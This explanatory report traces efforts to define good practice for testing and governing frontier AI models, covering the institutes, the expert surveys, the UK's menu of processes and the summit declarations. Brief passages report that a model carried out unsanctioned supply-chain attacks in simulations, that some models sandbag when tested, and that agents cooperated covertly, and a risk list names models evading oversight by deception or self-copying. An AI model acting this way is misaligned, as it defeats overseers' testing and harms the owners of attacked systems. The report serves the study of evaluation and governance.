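# Shared definitions of good practice in evaluating and governing frontier AI

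## What a shared definition of good practice is and who needs one

A shared definition of good practice for frontier AI is an agreed account of how to test the most capable AI models and act on the results. Its parts are spread across summit declarations, company policies, guidance from government testing bodies, technical standards and European law, and they are not always consistent.

One example is the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its developer, OpenAI, announced that the model had reached the level of hacking ability the company calls "Critical", meaning that with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI released it with stronger protections against harmful use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, ran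 its own simulations and reported on 28 September that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that other people's systems depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had also received Astra by early September, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). A separate body, the European Commission's AI Office, is the regulator that oversees the developers of such models under the EU's AI Act.

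The developer, the institute and the regulator all have to decide whether Astra was tested adequately, each for a different reason. OpenAI needs to know when it can stop testing and release the model. AISI needs to know whether its simulations are a fair guide to what Astra would do outside them, and how its findings bear on OpenAI's. The AI Office has to judge whether a company met a legal duty, which is hard while specialists still disagree about what a competent test looks like. If each uses its own definition of a competent test, they can reach different verdicts on the same model.

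Developers and third-party evaluators also need a shared definition. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, warned in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) that proving a product safe by ten different metrics in ten jurisdictions is inefficient and often prohibitively expensive. Third-party evaluators, organisations that test a model but neither develop nor regulate it, need to know what evidence both its developer and its regulator will accept.

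### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. Today's frontier models drop out of the category as better ones appear, and the category has no exact boundary. CSIS cited "frontier" as an example of a term on which governments had no consensus. The AI Act uses a numerical threshold, applying its stricter duties to models whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Computation is fairly easy to count, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

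An evaluation is a planned test that gathers evidence about what an AI model or system can do, tends to do, or can be stopped from doing. OpenAI's statement about security flaws concerns what Astra can do, while AISI's finding concerns what it tends to do, since the attacks in the simulations were unsanctioned. The two results are therefore compatible, and neither would show whether Astra's safeguards hold against a determined attacker.

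A benchmark is narrower. It is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes how the UK institute, AISI, tested a model from the developer Anthropic in spring 2026. AISI used "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a deliberately weakened system to find a hidden piece of text, and simulations of longer, multi-step attacks. A fixed set of such challenges can serve as a benchmark, but the score still depends on capability elicitation, the effort put into getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, settings and repeated attempts. AISI has found that raising the limit on how much computing an AI agent may use changes its measured ability, so two careful teams with the same tasks can report different scores.

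A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will identify, test for and limit severe risks from its models. Such a policy depends mostly on its thresholds, which are stated levels of capability or risk at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. OpenAI's "Critical" is one example. A threshold has practical force only if some evaluation can show whether a model has reached it.

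### Practice, commitment, standard and law

Four kinds of text can set out how a developer should behave. They may contain the same sentences, and they differ mainly in what happens when a developer ignores them.

| | Who writes it | Who checks it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good practice | Institutes, researchers, companies, anyone with enough standing | Nobody has a duty to; peers may | Criticism at most |
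| Voluntary commitment | The companies or governments that make the promise | The signatories themselves, and outsiders working from public evidence | Embarrassment, and perhaps pressure for a law |
| Technical standard | A recognised standards body | Auditors, certifiers, or the company itself | Loss of a certificate or a contract; legal trouble only where a law or contract refers to the standard |
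| Law | A legislature, or an agency acting under its authority | Regulators and courts | Orders, fines, a ban on sale |

Good practice is a way of working that informed people recommend but the law does not require. In November 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, opened a draft of this kind for comment, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from using a model. Anyone may comment until 22 February 2027, and any developer may disregard the final version. A technical standard is a written specification that a recognised standards body has adopted and against which conformity can be checked, so a document from a standards agency is not automatically a technical standard. NIST's *Super intelligence* distinguishes between the voluntary guidelines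 that the agency produces itself and the international technical standards whose development it supports.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company or government is not legally required to keep. In September 2026 President Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. His administration has not said how it will monitor what they do, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Six frontier developers back the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the government may also let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. That organisation might check whether the companies keep their promises, but it would answer to those same companies.

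Government testing in the UK is also voluntary, and leading developers have let the UK AI Security Institute examine models before release, as Stan (2026) explains in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations without submitting it to the institute, which had no legal power to require a submission. It was the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them, and Stan, drawing on reporting by Politico, writes that Anthropic appears to have agreed.

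That was a request, but over the summer the Trump administration had used the law. It banned exports of the earlier generation of Mythos over concern that users could get around the model's guardrails. Anthropic could not decline the ban, and foreign users lost access until the government restored it.

A text can also move between categories. A company can copy an institute's recommendation into its safety framework, which makes it a commitment, and a legislature can then require the company to follow its own framework. The AI Act made the AI Office responsible for codes of practice for developers of the most capable models, and CSIS expected the Office to borrow from the institutes' joint work if it found that work mature enough. People who draft good practice may be writing the first version of a legal duty, which is one reason they argue over the wording.

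### How to test, and what to do with the result

A definition of good practice may cover evaluation, governance or both. Evaluation covers which tasks to set, how much effort to put into eliciting the model's capabilities, how to score the results and how much confidence to place in the score. Governance covers who makes decisions, on what evidence and with what safeguards.

People can agree on a model's evaluation results and still disagree about how to govern it. OpenAI responded to its findings about Astra's capabilities by releasing the model while tightening its own controls. It isolated the model more strictly inside the company, encrypted saved copies, monitored everything the model did, including its written reasoning, and required an alignment evaluation that could block internal use. Someone else could accept all of OpenAI's measurements and still think that only vetted users should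 have such a model, which is how Anthropic distributes Mythos 5.1. Further testing would not resolve that dispute, because it is about how much risk to accept and who bears it.

The Group of Seven's code of conduct for AI developers calls for "robust" and "trustworthy" systems, but CSIS pointed out that it defines neither word technically. Governments had agreed on what they wanted but not on how to tell whether they had got it. CSIS proposed that regulators all measure robustness on the same scale, with each country requiring the level that suited its tolerance for risk.

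Car safety works roughly this way. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests new cars and publishes star ratings, and it also sets national safety standards. Although one agency does both, how a car performed is a separate question from what the law requires of it. The comparison makes AI testing look somewhat more consistent than it is, because every car can be crashed into the same wall, whereas a model's score varies with the tools and time the tester allows.

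### The institutes and the Network

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI and researches how to test it. The UK and the US announced the first ones in November 2023. Both institutes have since dropped the word "safety" from their names, but the term here covers any such body.

The British body has been called the AI Security Institute since 14 February 2025, according to a note at the top of an older post (AISI, 2024). It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its stated purpose is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. The new name is narrower than the work, since AISI lists studies of persuasion, fraud and workplace productivity alongside cyber attacks and biological models.

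The American body is part of NIST. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. An executive order of 29 September 2026 prompted the latest change by directing NIST to adopt the term "super intelligence", or SI, the president's preferred name for artificial intelligence in general. In older writing, "superintelligence" refers specifically to a machine that far exceeds human ability.

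Its mission has changed along with its name. In 2024 CSIS described the institutes' job as research, testing and guidance. The centre's current mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still covers all three. The centre develops best practices, makes voluntary agreements with developers, and leads evaluations of risks such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. But it must also assess the systems of US adversaries, guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, and work with NIST staff to ensure US dominance of international standards. The first two of the five focus areas that NIST (2026) presented in March concern the adoption of American AI, first at home and then overseas. Other governments also have commercial interests in this field, but few state them so plainly in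 a testing body's mandate.

The centre is also small and unsettled. ABC News put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and reported in November 2026 that it had no permanent head and that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to the White House. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported a plan to move three senior officials there. Critics fear that politics could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others expect the arrangement to bring it more influence and money. By August the centre had stopped publishing reports on how safely particular systems performed, and members of Congress were asking why. It still issues guidance, including November's draft on uplift. In June a House committee passed a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll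 Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Governments announced the plan at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and launched the Network that November as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* records that the Network took its present name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the UK also became its coordinator. Its task is to build internationally recognised ways of measuring what advanced AI can do, and it publishes guidance to that end. Its name mentions measurement and evaluation but not governance, and it has no power over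 developers or its own members. China is not a member, although the British and American institutes regularly test Chinese models.

Membership does not guarantee access to the models either. ENISA received Anthropic's Mythos 5 three months after the company had released it to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). When Mythos 5.1 bypassed the UK institute, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported British fears that only Washington would get to review frontier AI. Before the Network first met, the think tank The Future Society had recommended in its essay *Safer together* that institutes specialise and share their findings, but warned that those relying too heavily on partners could suffer if political shifts or diplomatic tensions ended the cooperation.

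### The stages of the work and three tests of success

Work on a shared definition has several overlapping stages. Experts collect the practices that most of them accept. Governments sign a common text, and companies make common promises. Testers agree on an evaluation method, then check whether different teams using it reach the same result. Somebody has to decide how much risk is too much. Developers report their findings, and outsiders check them. Finally, standards bodies and legislatures turn some of this into formal standards and laws.

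Every stage produces documents, so counting them makes it easy to overstate progress. It is more useful to ask whether the parties use the same words, get the same results, and act on those results in similar ways.

Using the same words is the least demanding test of a shared definition, and even that can fail. American officials now write "SI" where their partners in the Network write "AI". Readers can easily translate that, but a word like "critical" is more troublesome because two companies could both use it for a threshold and mean different abilities.

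To find out whether parties get the same results, two teams have to test the same model separately and compare their findings, including how uncertain each team is. Both teams need access to the model, so a government that delays its partners' access also delays the comparison.

Only an unwelcome result shows whether countries that share a definition act alike. One strong sign would be mutual recognition, which *Safer together* proposed in 2024. A model tested by one member's institute would gain credibility with all the others, and the developer would not have to repeat the work. Countries can act alike without having identical rules. Two countries using CSIS's measuring stick may get the same score and set different limits because one tolerates more risk. A shared definition of good practice cannot remove that difference, but it can prevent cases where countries set different limits because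 they tested differently without knowing it.

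## Why there was no common definition, and what experts agreed on anyway

Five obstacles kept governments and companies from agreeing on a definition of good practice, and all five remain. The science of testing AI is young, people use the word "safety" for different harms, and developers hold most of the evidence. A developer that takes more care than its rivals may lose customers to them, and no organisation has the authority to settle the question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on advanced AI to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes most of these obstacles. It presents them as general difficulties in managing AI risk, but each one also makes it harder to agree on a definition.

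### Tests that do not yet measure what they should

A rule that requires developers to run a certain test is only as good as the test. According to Bengio and colleagues, many benchmarks do not measure the skill they are meant to measure. In a multiple-choice test, for example, a model can often reach the right answer by a shortcut, which inflates its score. Good scores also reveal little about how a model behaves in use. In one experiment they cite, researchers gave language models extra training to make them sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. These models still scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. A developer could therefore have run the usual benchmarks, as it had promised, and missed the problem.

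Tests also go out of date. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes evaluation as an immature field and says that models soon reach the top scores on each new benchmark. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from ordinary use, and in experiments some have performed worse in tests than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. A test that measured last year's model accurately may understate what this year's can do. Systems in older safety-critical industries often have to meet a numerical reliability target. Computer scientists cannot yet give that kind of assurance about a frontier model, so drafters have no such target to adopt.

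### One word for different harms

Even the International AI Safety Report has changed its scope. The 2025 edition covered bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, but the 2026 edition leaves them out and concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, the UK minister Kanishka Narayan wrote of a "secure future" and of the country's AI Security Institute. In another, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that safety in the Global South is closely tied to inclusion and to the readiness of institutions, and asked for fair access to computing power and data.

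These differences lead to different tests. Someone worried mainly about biological weapons will want specialists with security clearance to test models and keep some of the results secret, while someone worried mainly about unequal treatment will want public tests in many languages. Both could sign a statement supporting "safety testing" and expect quite different work. Companies also choose which risks to focus on. Most of their safety frameworks cover weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and autonomous behaviour, and only a minority add harms such as large-scale discrimination or child sexual exploitation.

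A broad enough definition avoids the argument but doesn't help testers decide where to start. For example, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) defines safety as "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI", which excludes no kind of harm.

### Developers hold the evidence

Outsiders can seldom judge a practice by comparing companies that follow it with companies that do not. Developers publish only some of what they know about a model's training data, the problems that arose during development and the results of internal tests. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they sell. Independent scientists cannot simply repeat the work, because a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to an estimate by Bengio and colleagues.

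For example, research suggests that developers can keep a model from learning about biological threats by removing certain material from its training data. A drafter might well want to recommend this filtering, but companies disclose so little about their data that the drafter cannot easily find out which of them filter it, how thoroughly, or with what effect on the finished model. Companies have legitimate reasons for some of this secrecy, such as protecting intellectual property and keeping models secure, but some of it may conceal the use of unlicensed material.

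Governments withhold information too. In August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier AI but decided not to publish it, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*. Testers without access to the framework cannot adopt it or point out any mistakes.

### Moving first is costly and moving together may be illegal

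Extra testing delays a release, and a less cautious competitor can use the delay to win customers. So every company might prefer that all of them test thoroughly but still be unwilling to start alone. The obvious remedy is a joint rule, but competition law restricts what rivals may agree to.

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development in favour of stronger safety measures. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. According to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they argue that the companies made an illegal agreement and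 that slower progress would reduce the value of a subscription.

Amodei had anticipated the difficulty. In his essay, he asked the US government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to start work.

The plaintiffs do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down, Huamani (2026) writes in a longer version of the story. Nor do they object to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). On their view, then, a company may act alone, which brings back the original problem, or wait for the government. Their evidence against a private solution includes a July 2026 statement in which senior staff at several labs acknowledged "intense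 competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally and asked the government to support a global effort.

The suit is about the pace of development rather than shared testing methods, but the two are hard to separate. Good practice for frontier models usually includes conditions for holding a model back, and companies that adopt such a condition together have agreed to something that can delay a product. Their lawyers therefore have reason to be careful whatever the court decides.

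### Nobody had the authority to decide

The Network of AI safety institutes was not a standard-setting body, as Adan, Guest and Araujo pointed out in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, shortly before its first meeting in November 2024. It had no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions, and they thought it was more a gathering of organisations than an organisation itself. They wanted it to build consensus on what a safety framework should contain, since companies had promised to publish such frameworks with little agreement on what one was. But they advised it not to address how much risk is acceptable, because that depends more on values than on evidence.

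*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) also argues that the institutes are well suited to this work because they have technical staff, sit inside government and can bring people together. It sets out three possible models of cooperation, each with a different set of countries, so who would take part was still an open question.

A national legislature has authority only over its own territory, and major laws usually take years, while models improve from month to month. International decisions limit national sovereignty and leave less room for countries to try different rules, as Bengio and colleagues note. Linford (2026) reports in *Twenty nations ask the UN to referee the AI frontier* that twenty countries and the EU asked the United Nations in September 2026 for a watchdog with the power to verify compliance. OpenAI was promoting an American-led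 alternative, and neither the United States nor China joined the request. Those two countries produced almost nine in ten of the notable AI models of 2024, so a watchdog without them would cover few frontier developers.

### What 51 experts accepted in 2023

Specialists still agreed on a good deal. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) surveyed experts on which practices they accepted. They invited 92 experts in April and May 2023, and 51 replied. About half worked at AI companies and most of the others at universities, think tanks and nonprofits.

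The survey contained 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do, meaning companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Schuett and colleagues took the statements from what the companies already did or planned, from published proposals and from conversations with experts. Respondents scored each one from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average over all 50 was 1.39. These practices came top and bottom:

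| Most support | Mean | Least support | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 1.9 | Notify other labs before deployment | 0.4 |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 | Avoid deploying a model far more capable than any existing one | 0.6 |
| Commission third-party audits of models | 1.8 | Let researchers from other labs examine a model before deployment | 0.7 |
| Restrict who can use a model, and how | 1.8 | Notify people whom the model will harm | 0.9 |
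| Commission outside "red teams", who attack a model to find its weaknesses | 1.8 | Notify the government before deployment | 0.9 |

A majority agreed with every practice except notifying other labs, where about 42% agreed, only 13% disagreed, and the rest were neutral or did not know. Four of the five least popular practices would have a company deal with rivals, officials or members of the public whom it did not choose. Audits and red teams, which were more popular, also let outsiders in, but the company commissions them and can choose who does the work.

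Respondents from the companies were, on average, more favourable to the list than those from universities or civil society, but they seemed less keen on some of the practices that would burden them most. They rated pausing development after finding sufficiently dangerous capabilities at 1.4, against 1.9 among everyone else, and notifying the government at 0.5, against 1.5 among academics. With groups this small, neither difference was statistically significant, so both are weak evidence of real disagreement.

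The sample was also limited because Schuett and colleagues chose people they considered leading experts and, they admit, probably favoured those they knew. They suggest that a later survey should include safety engineers and people from aviation and nuclear power. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, 11 worked at Google DeepMind and none gave a Chinese affiliation. The researchers did not ask respondents for their reasons or specify when a company should start each practice, so one person may have agreed that a practice should start next year and another that it should start just before AGI.

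The vagueness of the statements matters most for anyone drafting a definition. "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits" leaves out who audits, with what access and against what criteria. Schuett and colleagues suspect that this abstraction raised agreement, and they see it as useful because others can fill in the detail once they know which practices have support. They seem only half right, because the survey is good evidence for which practices a definition should cover but almost no evidence for what it should say about each one. The list of practices was also incomplete, since respondents proposed another 50, nearly all of them mentioned by only one respondent each.

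During the survey period, 21 experts also met the researchers online to discuss what was hindering best practices. They named the lack of evaluation criteria and of agreed definitions, incentives to race, and antitrust concerns. This discussion took place three years before the subscribers went to court. The experts also worried that if a company disclosed a risk it had identified, someone might later use the disclosure against it in a lawsuit.

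### The British menu

Another way to find agreement is to collect what companies already do or have promised. The UK government did this in October 2023, in the week before the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, and it wrote *Emerging processes* partly to help readers understand and compare them. The document sets out nine processes:

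1. Responsible capability scaling, in which a company assesses risks, sets thresholds in advance and prepares to pause if the matching safeguards are not in place.
2. Model evaluations and red teaming, including evaluation by independent outsiders.
3. Model reporting and information sharing with governments, other developers and the public.
4. Security controls, above all for a model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need in order to run it.
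5. A reporting structure through which outsiders can tell the company about vulnerabilities.
6. Identifiers of AI-generated material, such as watermarks.
7. Research on the risks that AI poses.
8. Prevention and monitoring of misuse.
9. Controls and audits of training data, to remove material likely to give a model dangerous capabilities.

Many leading companies had already committed themselves to numbers 2 to 7 in July 2023. The UK government added the other three.

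The government called the practices in its document a "potential menu" and said that it was not recommending or requiring any particular combination. The reason was partly political, since the government described its approach to AI as pro-innovation and wanted measures in proportion to the risk. The reason was also technical. Some of the practices were already in use, others were only proposals, and the government warned that some "may ultimately prove technically infeasible or undesirable". For example, it advised companies to define each threshold by observations so specific that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached it. A standard would have needed tests that reliably detect every risk a company had identified, but the government acknowledged that the science of evaluation was probably too young to supply them.

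Because the document's nine processes are optional, no company can fail to comply with it, which is a drawback. A company could adopt three of them and truthfully say it was following the document.

Comparing the British document with the survey is still useful to a drafter. Both include risk assessment before release, testing for dangerous capabilities, outside scrutiny and monitoring for misuse. Because the two collected practices by different methods, it is fairly safe to treat these four as accepted. However, the British document would also have companies inform the government when a model reaches a risk threshold, and again before they deploy it. Notifying the government was among the least popular ideas in the survey, especially with people who worked at the companies.

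### Where expert agreement stands now

By 2026 the list of practices was longer and better organised. Bengio and colleagues divide risk management into identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the whole process. They list established methods for each, such as evaluation for dangerous capabilities, red teaming, staged release and incident reporting. Experts largely agree on what the methods are, but evidence that they reduce harm in the real world remains limited. There is also no established way to check a developer's decision, before release, that a remaining risk is acceptable.

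More than 30 governments and international organisations nominated the panel that advised on the text. This gives the text unusual standing, though the panel gave only technical feedback and the text makes no policy recommendations. The text lists China among the nominating countries, but not the United States.

The Singapore Consensus has a similar reach. Its first edition grew out of a conference in April 2025 and sorted safety research into assessing risk, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them after deployment. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the July 2026 update, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and of the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes. Nobody from the American institute contributed. The contributors all took part as individuals, which probably made it easier to agree but also means that their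 employers don't have to act on the result.

It is mainly an agreement about what to study. Casper and Mindermann say that it is not a policy document, and people can agree that better evaluations are needed while disagreeing about what to do until they exist. A companion report published with the 2026 edition is more practical, giving ten principles for managing AI agents, systems that act with little human oversight. For instance, an agent should have only the access its task requires, have an identity that others can trace, and stop when a person interrupts it. Workable tools already exist for some of the principles, but others, especially those for many agents acting together, are still research problems.

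Casper and Mindermann also explain why rivals might cooperate. Some safety work brings little competitive advantage but considerable shared benefit, which is why Boeing and Airbus collaborate on aviation safety. The argument is sound, but it applies only partly to evaluation. As Adan and colleagues noted, an institute might not want to share its elicitation techniques, because others could use them to build more powerful systems.

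The newest of these documents, *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026), covers a narrower subject. A model specification, or "model spec", is a document in which a developer describes how its model should behave. The Safe AI Forum published the paper in November 2026. Its 15 authors come from several countries and include researchers from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and the Shanghai AI Lab. The paper proposes a way of classifying specs, gives advice on writing and using them, and lists eight open problems. The subject suits an international group because people can agree on how to write a spec without agreeing on how the model should behave.

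The guidance was overdue, because companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI were already committing to describe their models' intended behaviour before there was any settled practice for doing so. The description has to include the principles a model should follow and the topics on which it should refuse. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* points out that this commitment leaves basic questions open, such as how detailed the principles have to be.

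Some of this agreement is between documents written by overlapping groups, which makes it weaker evidence of consensus than agreement between unconnected groups would be. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus, which draws on that report for its research proposals. Sören Mindermann advised on the report, was a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus and is an author of the paper on model specs. Such overlap is natural in a small field and helps keep the vocabulary consistent.

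### Whether early agreement fixes bad methods in place

Some people would rather wait until a method is known to work before experts write it down. Otherwise, they argue, auditors will train in it and companies will build teams around it, giving both reasons to defend it that have nothing to do with its merits. Bengio and colleagues describe this risk as part of an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers may entrench ineffective measures if they act early and may leave society exposed if they wait.

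Thresholds based on training computation, like the one in the AI Act, illustrate the danger. They suited a time when developers improved their models chiefly by using more computing power to train them. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it compute for longer while it works on an answer, and these thresholds do not measure that additional computation.

The usual reply is that guidance should be dated and revised, and there is some evidence that this happens. The Singapore Consensus gained a fourth area of research, on society's resilience to AI failures and misuse, after a year of growing incidents exposed gaps in prevention. Bengio's *International AI Safety Report: Second Key Update* (2025) appeared three months before the next full edition. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares company policies, also has dated versions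 that reflect changes in those policies.

All three texts are easy to revise, however, because they only describe or recommend, and nobody loses a contract or breaks a law when the wording changes. Revision gets slower once a standards body or a legislature has taken up a text. It also needs somebody with the money and authority to do it, which was one of the things missing in the first place. If revisions come too often, testers can no longer compare this year's results with last year's.

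The reply is stronger if drafters separate aims from methods. In 2023, 98% of respondents agreed that companies should test for dangerous capabilities. That aim still holds, though many of the tests available then are now out of date. A definition could state the aim in its main text and put the current methods in an annex with an expiry date. If the annex lapsed, testers would at least know they had no agreed method to follow, which is better than unknowingly using an obsolete one.

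Delay also limits later choices. The Partnership on AI's *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* warns of an "inconsistent patchwork of frameworks" if nobody coordinates, and companies have not waited for the science to mature. By December 2025, twelve had published safety frameworks, which their staff now follow. Those practices can also become hard to change, and people outside the companies had no say in them.

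## Getting governments to sign the same text

Governments can speak for people who had no say in companies' safety frameworks. Since 2023, governments have tried to agree on common texts, mostly at a series of AI summits. These texts are declarations that parliaments don't ratify and courts don't enforce. Their effect depends on what the drafters manage to include and which governments are willing to sign.

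### Four choices for the drafter

A summit's guest list limits what it can agree on. When the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, it invited China despite objections from some politicians in the governing party, and China signed the declaration of principles on the opening day. Agreement on practice was narrower. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies, without China, agreed that governments should have a role in testing new models before release.

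Drafters also have to decide which harms to name. If a declaration mentions biological weapons, officials can cite it when they ask for money to test models for that risk. A long list is easier to agree on than a short one because it includes every delegation's concern, but it gives testers no more guidance than a broad definition of "safety".

The verbs also determine what a government agrees to when it signs. Governments that "recognise" or "note" something accept only that it exists, and governments that "encourage" something are asking others to do it. "Commit" is a promise about the signatory's own conduct, though drafters can undo it by adding "as appropriate", which lets each signatory decide whether the promise applies. The subject of the verb matters too, because some of the firmest sentences in these texts describe the duties of someone who did not sign.

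Follow-up is the easiest of the four to neglect. It requires someone to carry out a promise by a set date and produce something others can inspect. The AI summits have no permanent secretariat, and each host writes its own agenda and can quietly drop what the previous host began.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments issued declarations at four summits between November 2023 and February 2026:

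| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | Nearly 60 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 88 countries and international organisations, including the US, China and the UK |
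| Notable absentees | Russia, which had no invitation | China | The US and the UK | No leading AI power |
| Main harms | Catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology | Chemical and biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | Unequal access, concentrated markets, energy use, false information | Mainly unequal access; security in general terms |
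| Evaluation | Developers have a strong responsibility to test; governments will work on metrics and tools | Institutes will cooperate on the science of testing; ministers will work on thresholds for severe risk | Nothing new; signatories note earlier voluntary commitments | A voluntary shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices |
| What the summit set in motion | The International AI Safety Report and further summits | The Network of AI safety institutes | Projects on public-interest AI, energy and work | Voluntary platforms for sharing tools and widening access |

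The number of signatories roughly tripled from Bletchley to New Delhi, while the passages on evaluation became less detailed. A broader group does seem to produce a less detailed text, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the Bletchley signatories included both the United States and China and still wrote plainly about catastrophic harm. They managed this by asking little of one another. They agreed that developers ought to test their models and accepted that national approaches might differ.

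Governments went furthest at Seoul. The leaders attached a statement of intent on the science of AI safety, and the Network grew out of it. The ministers described what would make a risk severe, such as a model's ability to meaningfully help a non-state group acquire chemical or biological weapons, or to escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They committed to developing proposals on thresholds with companies and researchers before the next summit in France. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not sign.

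The Paris statement of February 2025 contained no thresholds. The French hosts had renamed the event the AI Action Summit and focused it on access, jobs, energy and competition. The signatories commended the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments that companies had made at Seoul. The ministers at Seoul had set a deadline but had not added a sentence making a particular body responsible for meeting it, so nobody had to explain why the work had stopped.

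India had different priorities again, and called its event the AI Impact Summit. Its declaration is mostly about spreading the benefits of AI, and the signatories described its initiatives as voluntary and non-binding.

### Why the US and the UK stayed out in 2025

The two governments refused the Paris statement for nearly opposite reasons. The Trump administration had been in office for three weeks when Vice President JD Vance told the summit that nobody would win the future of AI "by hand-wringing about safety" and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also warned other countries against partnerships with authoritarian governments. The administration never published a detailed list of its objections, but the statement's focus on inclusion, sustainability and international governance differed greatly from the priorities in Vance's speech.

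The British government, by contrast, thought the text was too weak. A spokesperson said it lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security. The government denied that it was following Washington. Some critics doubted this, since Britain had founded the summit series and had obvious reasons to please a new American president. Its stated reason is consistent with its decision that same week to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

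It would have been hard to write a text that both the UK and the US would sign. Stronger language on security might have satisfied the UK, but it would not have addressed the US government's dislike of international governance. Yet the US signed in New Delhi a year later, even though the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the same summit that the administration "totally" rejected global governance of AI. It could do both because the New Delhi text did not commit it to anything. The number of signatories is therefore a poor measure of agreement, and a better one is which governments signed something they would rather have avoided.

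### The Call for Control

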